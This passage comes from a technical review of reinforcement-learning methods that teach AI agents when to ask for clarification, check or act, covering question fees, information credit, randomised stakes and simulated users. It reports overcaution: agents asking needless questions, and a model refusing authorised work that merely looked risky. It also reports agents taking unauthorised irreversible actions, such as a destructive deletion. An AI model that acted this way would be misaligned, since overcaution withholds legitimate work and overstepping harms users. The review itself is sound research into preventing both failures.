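where *S* is the reward for finishing the task, *D* the damage penalty, *c* and *k* the prices of a question and a check, and the two *n* the numbers of each. This keeps the thresholds for acting, checking and asking where they should be, but the developer has to decide what counts as one question. If the program counts messages, the agent can put six questions into one message and pay once.

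Another option is to charge by length. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give the assistant and the user a word limit *B* for each message. A message of *w* words costs

$$\frac{\max(0,\; w - B)}{B},$$

so it is free up to the limit and costs 1 at twice the limit. In their tests on ambiguous factual questions, with no training involved, an assistant based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B asked 1.9 questions per query when the limits were 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. With limits four times as high it asked 5.6. The quality of its answers rose only from 0.537 to 0.553 on a scale from 0 to 1. Word limits suit long-winded questions better than frequent ones, since any number of short questions is free.

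A developer may not know what an interruption is worth but have a good idea of how many people will put up with. In that case the developer can fix a budget and let the training program find the fee. Rajput and Vogelstein did this for a 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder. They limited the average number of questions per problem to *d* and used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that the program itself adjusts to meet the limit. After each batch, the program sets

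$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\bar q - d),$$

where *q̄* is the average number of questions in the batch, and keeps λ between 0 and 10. If the budget is 0.5 and the model asks 0.9 questions per problem, λ rises by 0.04. The advantage used for the update is the advantage for passing tests minus λ times the advantage for asking questions. The simulated user also counts the separate requests in each message, so a message with three questions uses up three and bundling gains nothing.

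The problems came from a benchmark in which every description was deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The model could question the simulated user before submitting code, and the reward was the share of hidden tests the code passed. Two training runs at each of three budgets gave the following results on 417 new problems.

| Budget per problem | Questions asked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
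| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a budget of 0.75, the model asked fewer questions than before training and passed more tests. With 0.5 it asked about half as many and did no worse than the untrained model. Budgets above 1.0 brought no further gain, and budgets of 0 and 0.25 left the model worse than it started.

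Better questions explain only part of the improvement. At the largest budgets, λ stayed near zero, so those runs were ordinary reinforcement learning, yet they also improved on the untrained model. With a budget of 1.0, the model passed 81.1% of tests on problems where it asked nothing, up from 73.7%, which suggests that it had become better at writing code. Every problem description in the benchmark is unclear, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the trained model would ask questions when it had no reason to. Failing a hidden test does no damage, so these agents never had to judge stakes.

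For an agent whose actions can do damage, a question budget has the weakness that the penalty it produces, λ, depends on the mix of training tasks, whereas a fixed penalty does not. Suppose the budget is one question for every two tasks. If 80% of the tasks are dangerous enough to justify a question, λ rises until the agent skips some questions that it should ask. If only 10% are, the agent can ask four needless questions for every justified one before λ rises above zero, and those questions go unpenalized, as Composer's did. A developer can therefore use a budget to find a reasonable penalty on a realistic mix of tasks, then keep that penalty fixed when the mix changes. In Rajput and Vogelstein's system, the developer would also have to convert λ into units of reward, because the program rescales the rewards and the question counts separately before it combines them.

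### Credit for what the answer adds

Fees treat a useful question and a useless one alike and leave it to the rest of the reward to tell them apart. That signal can be weak, because the reward arrives at the end of the task and also depends on everything else the agent did. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, add a separate reward for each question, based on how much the user's answer helps. Their method, CIGAsk, is for question answering. After each clarifying question, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct final answer *y*\* twice, once with the user's reply *u* in the conversation and once with the reply removed. The credit is

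$$0.3 \times \big[\log P(y^* \mid \text{with } u) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{without } u)\big],$$

with the difference limited to between −0.5 and 2. If the reply raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the question earns about 0.48. If the reply changes nothing, the question earns nothing.

This credit can only reinforce questions that the model already asks, and after its initial supervised training the model never asked any. Li and colleagues therefore add a second term that depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous. Asking about an ambiguous query earns +0.3, and failing to ask about one earns −0.3. Asking about a clear query also earns −0.3, and answering it directly earns no bonus. Asking therefore scores 0.6 more than not asking when the query is ambiguous and 0.3 less when it is clear, so this term alone favors asking whenever the probability of ambiguity exceeds one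 third. That threshold does not depend on the stakes, and it stays the same if every 0.3 is replaced by another value. To make the threshold depend on the stakes, a developer would have to increase the penalty for a missing question with the potential damage while keeping the penalty for a needless one fixed.

On questions about financial tables, the full method raised the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 0.581 to 0.795, measured by their word overlap with the correct ones. The two terms did different jobs:

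| Training reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No credit for information | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| No ambiguity term | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The full method still produces many needless questions. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 queries the model would ask questions on 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. The credit for information seems to contribute to this. It can reach 0.6 for one question, which is more than the 0.3 penalty for asking about a clear query, and the model earns it when a reply makes the correct answer more probable, even if the model would have answered correctly without that reply. But the same training led Gemma-2-9B to ask questions on 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of the clear ones, so the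 method does not always cause this problem.

An answer can be informative without being worth anything. Learning which of two empty folders the user meant removes all uncertainty about the request and prevents no damage. The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, REVOIR, avoids this by estimating what the agent would do with the answer. Before each turn, the program lists several guesses at what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then drafts some questions, simulates the user's reply under each guess, and estimates how good the agent's next action would be after that reply. It asks only if

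$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of acting after the reply}] - \text{cost of question and reply} > \text{value of acting now}.$$

This generalizes the rule *eM* > *c* to cases where the answer can improve the action as well as prevent an error. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a variant that values questions only for reducing uncertainty. At the highest word limits, the variant asked 9.1 questions per query, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and gave slightly better answers.

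REVOIR also takes into account that the user may correct the agent afterwards. When the simulated user could do so, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions at the same limits instead of 5.6, and the user made 1.3 corrections. With corrections allowed, an assistant that asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed threshold asked more questions, 9.9 instead of 3.9. For agents with tools, a later correction can replace a question when the action is easy to undo, such as renaming a file, but not when it is a permanent deletion.

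REVOIR also worked well in simulated household tasks, where an agent prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, while a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. REVOIR involves no training and needs many model calls for each decision, but a developer could use its estimates as training labels for an agent that decides faster.

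### Discounts for checks

Checks need a price too, or the agent will read the same record five times before changing it. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, charge for them by multiplication. In one of their tasks, a coding agent has to load a data file without knowing its format. It can run a test that reveals one of three formatting details, or it can guess and run its code. The reward is

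$$R = \text{success} \times d_u^{\,U} \times d_c^{\,C},$$

where *U* is the number of tests, *C* the number of times the agent runs its code, and both discounts *d* are at most 1. With a test discount of 0.9, each test costs the agent a tenth of whatever reward it has left.

A discount works well when every task is worth the same, but it does not let caution grow with the stakes. Suppose a check raises the chance of success from 95% to 99.9% and multiplies the reward by 0.9. For a task worth *V*, the agent then expects 0.899*V* with the check and 0.95*V* without it, so it should skip the check whatever *V* is. If the check instead cost a fixed 30 cents, it would be worthwhile for any task worth more than about $6. Discounts are worse when the reward can be negative. A damage penalty of 1,000 shrinks to 900 after one check, so an agent that is about to cause damage gains 100 from a check that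 finds nothing.

Ding and colleagues use rewards of zero or more, so the second problem does not arise in their experiments. But they found that discounting the reward correctly may not be enough. They varied how much testing reduced the reward relative to running code, and trained the model Qwen3-8B on the discounted reward with GRPO. The trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt, even when tests reduced the reward a lot and failed attempts reduced it only a little.

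The agent struggled partly because it did not know its own chance of being wrong. The file's name hinted at the format, and Ding and colleagues trained a small separate model to turn the name into probabilities. When the agent received these probabilities during training, it began to try its code first when that made sense. The average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268, but the agent's behaviour now changed with the size of the penalty. In a simpler puzzle about finding a prize in one of three boxes, the untrained model followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and in 94% with them. An agent in charge of a production database would need a similar estimate of its chance of error, and probably also an estimate of the damage an error would do.

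### Comparing the alternatives directly

The training labels for SURE-Act, Liu and colleagues' controller, come from trying every permitted option in copies of the same situation. They therefore show what happens both when the agent asks and when it doesn't, whereas the reward for a single rollout reflects only one of the two. Trying the options at 1,036 decision points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool-using agents, gave 3,115 outcomes. Each outcome's utility is its success minus weighted penalties for interaction and for critical errors, which are unauthorised irreversible actions.

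Such data can show whether a particular question was needless, but comparing options on one run each is noisy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling, the best option changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

The controller learned to predict all three parts of the utility and to rank the options at each decision point. Adding the ranking raised the average utility of its choices by 0.031. On complete tasks similar to the training data, the controller lowered the interaction cost and raised the benchmark's overall score by 0.034, which is within the range of its gains on unfamiliar tasks. Two simpler rules for when to ask or act, one adapted from Ding and colleagues, intervened at every decision point and scored about 0.15 lower than the controller.

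The controller did well partly because it limited its interventions. It permanently returned control to the agent once it had proposed the same option three times in a row. Without this limit, it intervened at 93% of decision points and scored 0.071 lower than the agent alone.

It also avoided needless questions by asking almost none, on 0.36% of decisions. Decision points where asking would have been best accounted for 45% of the utility it lost compared with perfect choices.

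The penalty for a critical error does not vary with the size of the harm. Refunding $5 without permission and wiping a database would both subtract a weight of 1. Liu and colleagues also tried weights of 0.5 and 2, and neither clearly changed the utility of the controller's choices. That is unsurprising, since critical errors were about equally common after every option. Changing the weight also still penalizes the refund and the database wipe equally, so the controller has no incentive to be more careful with the database.

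Even a penalty that did grow with the harm could get lost in the ranking step, as Liu and colleagues show with a counterexample. Let *D* be the observed difference in utility between two options and *d* the difference that the controller predicts. The ranking loss for the pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; |D| - \text{sign}(D)\,d\big).$$

Suppose that *D* is +0.9 in 11% of cases and −0.1 in the other 89%. The first option is better by 0.01 on average. But when the prediction *d* starts at zero, each case pushes it towards the sign of that case's difference with the same force, however large the difference is. The more frequent small differences therefore outweigh the large ones, and the loss is lowest at *d* = −0.1, which ranks the second option higher.

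Confirmations before risky actions have this pattern. In the earlier example with a 2% chance of a $1,000 mistake, asking is $998 better than acting in two cases out of 100 and $2 worse in the other 98. Asking is $18 better on average, but the ranking loss favours acting, so the hindsight problem now comes from the loss function instead of the grader. Raising the damage to a million dollars would not change the ranking, because the mistake would still be the less frequent outcome.

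SURE-Act's training also includes a squared-error term, which does train the controller toward averages, so it may not make this mistake. A developer could rely on that term alone, or average several runs of each option before ranking them. Averaging can require many runs. If acting without asking has a 2% chance of causing an error, it takes 35 runs to have a better than even chance of seeing one.

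### Rewards for the act of confirming

If an agent asks too rarely, a developer may reward it for asking. With a bonus *b* for each confirmation, asking raises the agent's expected reward when *eM* + *b* > *c*. If *b* exceeds *c*, the penalty for asking, this holds even when there is no risk.

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) use a reward of this type only for certain requests. They classify requests to tool-using agents as benign, malicious or sensitive. On a sensitive request, the agent earns 1 if it asks for confirmation and then follows the answer, and 0 otherwise. On a benign request, it loses the reward if it asks for confirmation, so it cannot earn full reward by always asking.

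During training, the simulated user's answer is a random yes or no. This teaches the agent to obey a refusal, which is valuable, but the agent cannot learn which actions a person would want to stop, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the action is wrong. The agent also gets no more reward for a well-researched question than for a careless one. In one example that the paper presents as a success, a system administrator asks the agent to delete temporary files from an old cache folder. Without looking in the folder, the agent asks for approval with a request that contains only the name of the deletion tool. The question is needless if the files are disposable, and it doesn't help the administrator notice if something important is in the folder.

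On the paper's own tests, this training raised the smaller of two models' scores from 0 to 98.9 on sensitive requests and from 56 to 97 on ordinary tasks. But the larger model fell from 95.5 to 68.5 on a public test of calling tools correctly, and from 74.8 to 32.2 on a version based on real users' requests. Sha and colleagues do not report how much of that drop came from unnecessary confirmations.

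Research on question answering gives more direct evidence that rewarding questions can produce empty ones. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus for asking about ambiguous queries, but only one version was also rewarded for the information in the reply. Both learned to ask questions at about the same rate. The version without the second reward didn't learn to ask useful ones, and the quality of the answers that followed its questions fell to nearly zero.

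Rewarding checks creates the same problem. An agent that gets a bonus for reading a record before changing it gets the same bonus for reading the wrong record, or for reading the right one and ignoring what it contains. Under a damage penalty, a check improves the agent's reward only if it changes what the agent does. If a developer needs a bonus to start the behaviour, it should probably be smaller than the amount deducted for each check and be removed later in training.

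### Simulated users who are always right

Training needs more answers than people can give, so most of these systems use another language model to simulate the user. Rajput and Vogelstein's simulated user has the complete specification and gives the same correct answer every time. Li and colleagues' simulated user knows what the query was meant to ask. An agent trained with such a user learns how useful questions are when the answers are reliable.

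An agent also learns to ask less when answers are unreliable. Li and colleagues replaced their simulated user, GPT-4o, with a much smaller model, whose reply matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked by hand. The agent trained with the smaller model asked questions on 46.2% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% for the agent trained with GPT-4o. If unreliable answers reduce asking, an agent trained with perfect answers will ask more often than real users' answers justify.

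Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software blog Hyrax reports a test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If the user catches a share *s* of the agent's errors and approves everything else, asking pays when *seM* > *c*. With an error probability of 2% and a $2 question, the damage at which asking starts to pay depends heavily on that share:

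| Errors the user catches | Asking pays above |
|---|---|
| 100% | $100 |
| 17% | about $590 |
| 5% | $2,000 |

An agent trained with a simulated user who catches every mistake would ask about every action in between, but the real user would approve most of the mistakes. Worse, after each approval the agent would act as if the risk were gone.

A needless question takes the user's time and also adds to fatigue, which makes them less likely to catch later errors. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a $100,000 mistake. Asking a user who catches 17% of errors prevents $340 of expected damage, but only $100 if fatigue lowers that rate to 5%. If 50 needless prompts caused the drop, each one cost $4.80 in lost protection, more than twice the $2 fee. The $4.80 figure is only illustrative, and people may pay more attention to rare questions about important decisions. Hyrax notes that users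 reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts.

Simulated users can also be stricter than people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read conversations with their simulated user and judge whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, in several cases because the answer looked satisfactory even though it contradicted what the user had meant.

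The same researchers tested a less attentive simulated user, who answered one question in five with a remark such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still roughly matched or beat the alternatives. A dismissive reply is fairly harmless, though, because the agent can tell that it has learned nothing, whereas it can't tell a tired user's "yes" from a careful one.

Jackson and colleagues train on real users instead of simulated ones, which removes this source of error but did not stop Composer from asking too many questions. Developers who rely on simulation could have the simulated user approve some harmful actions, and do so more often as the number of earlier prompts grows. A needless question early in a rollout would then make a later disaster more likely, so the damage penalty would also discourage needless questions.

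## Drawing the stakes at random during training

Penalties for causing damage and for asking questions determine which action earns the most reward on each training task, but not what the agent learns to look at when it chooses. If the large losses in training always come with the same tool or the same wording, an agent can earn full reward by recognising that cue, without considering how much is at stake. To prevent this, a developer can draw the stakes at random, independently of everything else in the task.

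### One task at many sizes

Take a hypothetical task in which the agent has to refund an invoice, and the database contains two customers with the same name. The agent picks the wrong one 2% of the time. A program can give this task random stakes as follows:

1. Draw an amount, say $38,000.
2. Write it into the invoice and into every record that depends on it, such as the ledger and the customer's balance, so that the records agree.
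3. Set the damage penalty for refunding the wrong customer to 38,000.
4. Leave the request, the tools, the two customers, the reward for finishing and the prices of questions and checks as they were.
5. Run a whole group of rollouts with that amount, and draw a new amount for the next group.

The last step matters because the advantage compares each rollout with the others in its group. If the amounts differed within a group, one $100,000 mistake would lower the group's average reward so much that another rollout with a careless $10 mistake would get a positive advantage.

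The method also works for stakes other than money. The program can vary how many records have no other copy, or the age of the newest backup. With an hour-old backup, the deletion at PocketOS would have done much less harm. The range has to suit the task, because an agent that asks about a $400,000 refund for a toaster may be reacting to an apparent typing error rather than to the stakes.

### Cues that stand in for size

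Suppose that refunds in training range from $5 to $80 and bank transfers from $10,000 to $500,000. If the agent has a 2% chance of error and a question costs $2, it should ask about anything above $100. On these tasks, "ask before every transfer" earns the same reward as "ask above $100", so training will not favour the second rule over the first. An agent that has learned the first rule will ask about a $15 transfer but issue a $40,000 refund without asking, which saves $2 on the refund at an average loss of $800.

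Appearances can mislead agents in this way. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests tool-using agents on several versions of the same workflow, varying separately how risky the task looks and whether the agent has permission for it. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but lacked authorisation, and completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but were authorised. It evidently noticed missing permission without alarming wording, but a risky appearance seems to have kept it from doing authorised work.

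A matched pair is two copies of a task that differ only in the amount at stake, such as a $40 refund and a $40,000 refund. If, over many runs, the agent asks about the larger refund more often, the amount must be the reason. A developer can score pairs as the AgentAbstain benchmark does, counting a pair as solved only if the agent acts on the small refund and asks about the large one. An agent that asks at random with probability *q* solves *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs, which is at most a quarter. In training, pairs also ensure that each tool, phrase and trap appears equally often with small and large sums in every batch.

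Some pairs should vary a large number that doesn't affect the stakes, such as the total row count in the SafeTask example. A developer could also pair a $40 refund on order 512 with a $40 refund on order 8,400,512. The agent should treat both refunds the same way. Without such pairs, the agent might learn to ask whenever it sees a long number.

Tests also need to include amounts as large as those the agent will handle in real use. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* describes the natural mistake of trying out a model with $1,000 of investments and then giving it one's retirement savings. In the paper's hypothetical financial choices, models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across stakes, so a model that behaves well with $1,000 may not do so with a much larger sum.

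### Which amounts to draw

A log-uniform draw between $1 and $1,000,000 makes every factor of ten equally likely, so half the tasks fall below $1,000. A uniform draw would put only about 0.1% of tasks there. To draw log-uniformly, the program picks *x* uniformly between 0 and 6 and sets *M* = 10<sup>*x*</sup>.

In the earlier three-band example, an agent with a 2% error probability should act when the stakes are below $20, check between $20 and $340, and ask above that. The log-uniform draw puts 21.7% of tasks in the lowest band, 20.5% in the middle and 57.8% in the highest. With the uniform draw, only about three tasks in 10,000 fall below $340, so the agent would rarely see a case where it shouldn't ask.

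The draw also determines how much an agent gains by learning to read the amount. Leave out the check, so that asking pays above $100. An agent that always asks loses $2 per task. If it learns to act without asking below $100, it saves on average

$$\int_{1}^{100} (2 - 0.02M)\, f(M)\, dM,$$

where *f* is the probability density of the draw. The table gives the results for three draws (all the figures are illustrative).

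| Draw | Tasks below $1,000 | Average loss, never asking | Saved by acting below $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $1 to $1 million | 0.1% | $10,000 | $0.0001 |
| Log-uniform, $1 to $1 million | 50% | $1,448 | $0.52 |
| Log-uniform, $1 to $10,000 | 75% | $21.71 | $0.79 |

In all three cases, always asking is much better than never asking, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to take the amount into account will learn to ask about everything. After that, its only incentive to stop asking about small sums is the saving in the last column. With the uniform draw, that saving is a hundredth of a cent per task, so training would probably leave the agent asking about every task, even though the reward is correct for each one.

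The narrower log-uniform draw puts half the tasks on each side of the $100 threshold and so teaches the distinction best, but the agent never trains on a six-figure sum. The threshold rises to $2,000 if the error probability falls to 0.1%. A good range should therefore cover the thresholds for all the error probabilities the agent is likely to have, as well as the largest sums it will handle.

Rescaling the rewards can reverse the failure. If the program divides all rewards in an episode by *M*, as described earlier, then with the wider log-uniform draw, always asking lowers the reward by 0.145 per task on average, and never asking lowers it by 0.02. An agent that ignores the amount would therefore learn never to ask. Depending on the scale of the rewards, an agent that can't read the amount can be timid or reckless, and matched pairs would reveal the problem in both cases.

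Large sums can appear more often in training than in real use without biasing an agent that reads the amounts, because the best action for a $38,000 refund doesn't depend on how common such refunds are. More frequent errors would change the best action, so Dong and colleagues reweight their rollouts after making hidden hazards more common in training.

### Stated and inferred stakes

A developer can state the stakes in the prompt as a rule, such as "a wrong answer loses 9 points". In most real work, the agent has to infer the stakes from facts such as the amount on an invoice. The training program can randomise a stated penalty by changing one line of the prompt, but it has to change the environment to randomise stakes that the agent must infer.

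When the agent doesn't know the stakes, looking them up can be worthwhile even if doing so catches no errors. Suppose a volume has a 90% chance of belonging to staging, where a wrong deletion costs $10, and a 10% chance of belonging to production, where it costs $100,000. If there is a 2% chance that the deletion is wrong, deleting the volume immediately costs about $200 on average, and asking first costs $2. If the agent instead spends $0.30 to read the volume's record and asks only if the volume belongs to production, the average cost is $0.68. If the prompt always states the stakes during training, the agent gets no reward for learning to look them up. A developer could state the stakes in the prompt for some tasks and leave them in the records for others.

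### Drawing a stated penalty at random

The direct evidence on random penalties comes from question answering, with the penalty stated in the prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a confidence threshold *t* uniformly between 0 and 1 and told the model to answer only if its confidence was above *t*. The reward was Kalai and colleagues' score for that threshold. They call this method explicit risk thresholding.

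On competition problems, the model's rates of abstention and error did not follow the stated threshold *t*. The model also abstained too much at *t* = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and often got fewer problems right than a model trained on the ordinary reward.

When the threshold *t* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the penalty for a wrong answer, λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), is far from uniform. It exceeds *x* with probability 1/(1 + *x*), so half the problems have a penalty below 1, one in a hundred has a penalty above 99, and the mean is infinite. Wu and colleagues blame the failure on the noise of training across so many thresholds. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace it mainly to group normalisation, and they got a model to follow stated targets after changing the training. They also limited λ to 9, with a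 mean of about 1.4, by setting the target to 0 in 10% of cases and drawing it uniformly between 0 and 0.9 in the rest.

Wu and colleagues had more success when they averaged over the thresholds instead of drawing one. In this version, the model states a confidence *p* with its answer. The reward is the average, over all thresholds, of what the model would have earned if it had answered only when *p* was at least the threshold. For uniform thresholds and rescaled rewards, this average is

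$$2pv - p^2,$$

where *v* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model maximises it by reporting its true probability of being correct. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting the thresholds by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is equivalent to a log-uniform draw of λ and leads to a logarithmic score.

After training, a simple program can apply any threshold to the model's stated confidence. For an agent, the program would compare *eM* with the asking cost. It would still need an estimate of *M*, which this training doesn't teach the model to make.

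### One model or several

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li compare using a separate model for each penalty for wrong answers with using a single model for all the penalties. They first trained five copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems, giving each copy its own fixed penalty.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
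| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

They then trained one model with a penalty drawn at random from the same five values and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five values, did slightly better. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward under the random draw is the same as with a constant penalty of 3.6. Mohamadi, Wang and Li suggest that the single model had partly learned to act as if the penalty were constant, just as the refund agent above might learn to respond only to the average amount.

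He and colleagues cite the paper for the view that one model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty, but the paper calls the single model an open optimisation problem. He and colleagues succeeded with a model of similar size, so a hard limit on capacity is unlikely.

Separate models are a workable fallback for question answering, but they suit agents less well. Something has to determine the stakes before choosing a model, and the stakes can change from one step of a task to the next.

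*Honesty over Accuracy* also combines the models in a sequence. A program tries the most cautious model first and passes the problem to a bolder one only if the first abstains. The share of wrong answers rises from 2.8% with one model to 6.9% with four and 10.0% with all five, so a developer could stop the sequence earlier when the stakes are high.

### Does the varying reward do anything?

A model that becomes more cautious after this kind of training may be responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to what the reward taught it. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) included a control for this in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with stated thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85, which it had not seen in training. A correct answer earned 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer lost an amount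 equal to the threshold, and abstaining earned 0.

Terven and colleagues compared four ways of training, with three runs of each. Two kept one threshold per question and differed only in whether the program compared responses in groups of four or eight. The third showed each question with all three thresholds. The fourth, a control, used the same prompts as the third, but its reward always used a threshold of 0.75. They also trained a separate selector, a copy of the model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. A program then compared the selector's estimate with the threshold.

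| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, groups of four | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 |
| One threshold, groups of eight | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 |
| All thresholds, groups of eight | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Same prompts, fixed reward | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

The model with the varying reward scored 0.036 higher than the control on average, but the 99% interval runs from −0.022 to 0.084, and the control did better in one of the three runs. The varying reward did not make the model detectably more sensitive to the stated threshold. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions answered fell by 2.0 percentage points with the varying reward and 2.2 points in the control.

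These runs were short, with 504 questions and 252 updates each, so they can't show that the method fails in general. The reward may also have been too weak. He and colleagues found that a model given the same reward throughout training failed to distinguish its targets. Terven and colleagues point out that if all the sampled responses to a question are answers rather than abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount. Mean-centring then cancels the difference, so the model learns nothing from that question's threshold.

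With the selector, the share of questions answered fell from about 41% at the lower threshold to 21% at the higher one, as expected, because a program applies the threshold. But the selector's estimates generalized poorly to a second set of questions, where its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than abstaining every time.

### Whether open models follow a stated rule

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested how open models respond to stated rules without special training. The main tests used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again on factual questions. The prompt stated that abstaining would earn *t* points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the model should answer only if its probability of being correct was above *t*.

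Adding one line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate at a threshold of *t* = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it. A developer who tested only one threshold could easily mistake the effect of the added line for caution.

Even when Moon gave the models a proposed answer and its probability of being correct, they scored only 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so misjudging their own answers was not the only reason they failed. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, with the added line, their abstention rates rose by only 3.4 and 2.6 points between the two thresholds. A model can therefore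 respond to the rule when someone supplies the probability and still hardly apply the rule to its own answers.

Moon then fine-tuned one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, using supervised training without a reward. One version was trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later one with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Stated threshold | Answered, two thresholds in training | Answered, four thresholds in training |
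|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

When trained with two thresholds, the model answered less often at 0.3 than at 0.5, the reverse of what it should do. At 0.9, only 3.3% of the training examples called for an answer, so the model could learn to treat the wording of that threshold as an instruction to abstain. When trained with four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, including at thresholds absent from training. Moon trained the four-threshold version only once and on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement. That version also failed a test defined in advance, because its decisions at new thresholds didn't match the training rule closely enough.

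Even so, the result is a reason to train on many values rather than a few extreme ones. If an agent trained only on refunds of $5 and $500,000, it could make the same mistake by memorising one response for each amount.

The learned caution also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the version trained with two values went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 to more than 90%, and the version trained with four values changed similarly. Randomizing the stakes does not prevent a model from relying on a cue that stays constant throughout training, so a developer also needs to vary the wording of the prompts.

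### The missing experiment with agents

No published study seems to draw amounts or record counts at random while training a tool-using agent. Dong and colleagues come closest, but they vary whether a hidden hazard exists, not how much damage it would do. Another of their benchmarks, CAPE-Bench, contains matched pairs that differ in one hidden fact, which determines whether the requested action is a violation. In the training data for SURE-Act, Liu and colleagues give every critical error the same weight.

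Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for checking. This poses much the same problem as varying the stakes, because whether a check is worthwhile depends on the penalty relative to the possible loss. Their trained agent ignored the penalty until it received estimates of its chance of being wrong, and an agent trained with random stakes may ignore the stakes in the same way.

Research on random variation in other parts of the environment suggests that the stakes themselves have to vary. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter tool-using model on tasks with disturbed observations and actions. Its accuracy on a separate category, called reward perturbations, was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on undisturbed tasks. When a training set of the same size also included reward perturbations, accuracy reached 30.3%. Variation in other parts of the task therefore provided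 only about a third of the gain, though these results are evidence about robustness rather than caution.

Scoring in real sums of money also makes results noisy. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents run simulated businesses, and a quarter that ends early counts as a loss of $25,000. On one business, a trained agent earned $1,203 more per quarter than the untrained model, but only because one of the untrained model's twelve quarters ended early. Over completed quarters, the trained agent earned $859 less. Both differences are well within the margin of error. With stakes up to a million dollars, average reward would be an even less reliable measure of progress, whereas the rate of asking on matched pairs doesn't depend on whether a rare mistake occurred.

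An experiment with agents could adapt the control that Terven and colleagues used. One agent would train on random amounts with matching damage penalties, and a second would train on the same amounts with a constant penalty. Both would then be tested on matched pairs with new tools and new amounts, some with the amount in the prompt and others with it only in the records. If the number of questions rose more steeply with the amount for the first agent than for the second, the difference would have to come from the reward.

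## How the training algorithm can lose the size of a penalty

Drawing the stakes at random can teach an agent only if a larger penalty changes the update to the model. With GRPO it often doesn't, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (group normalisation) can remove the size of the penalty completely. He et al. showed this for models that answer questions or abstain, and the algebra is the same for agents.

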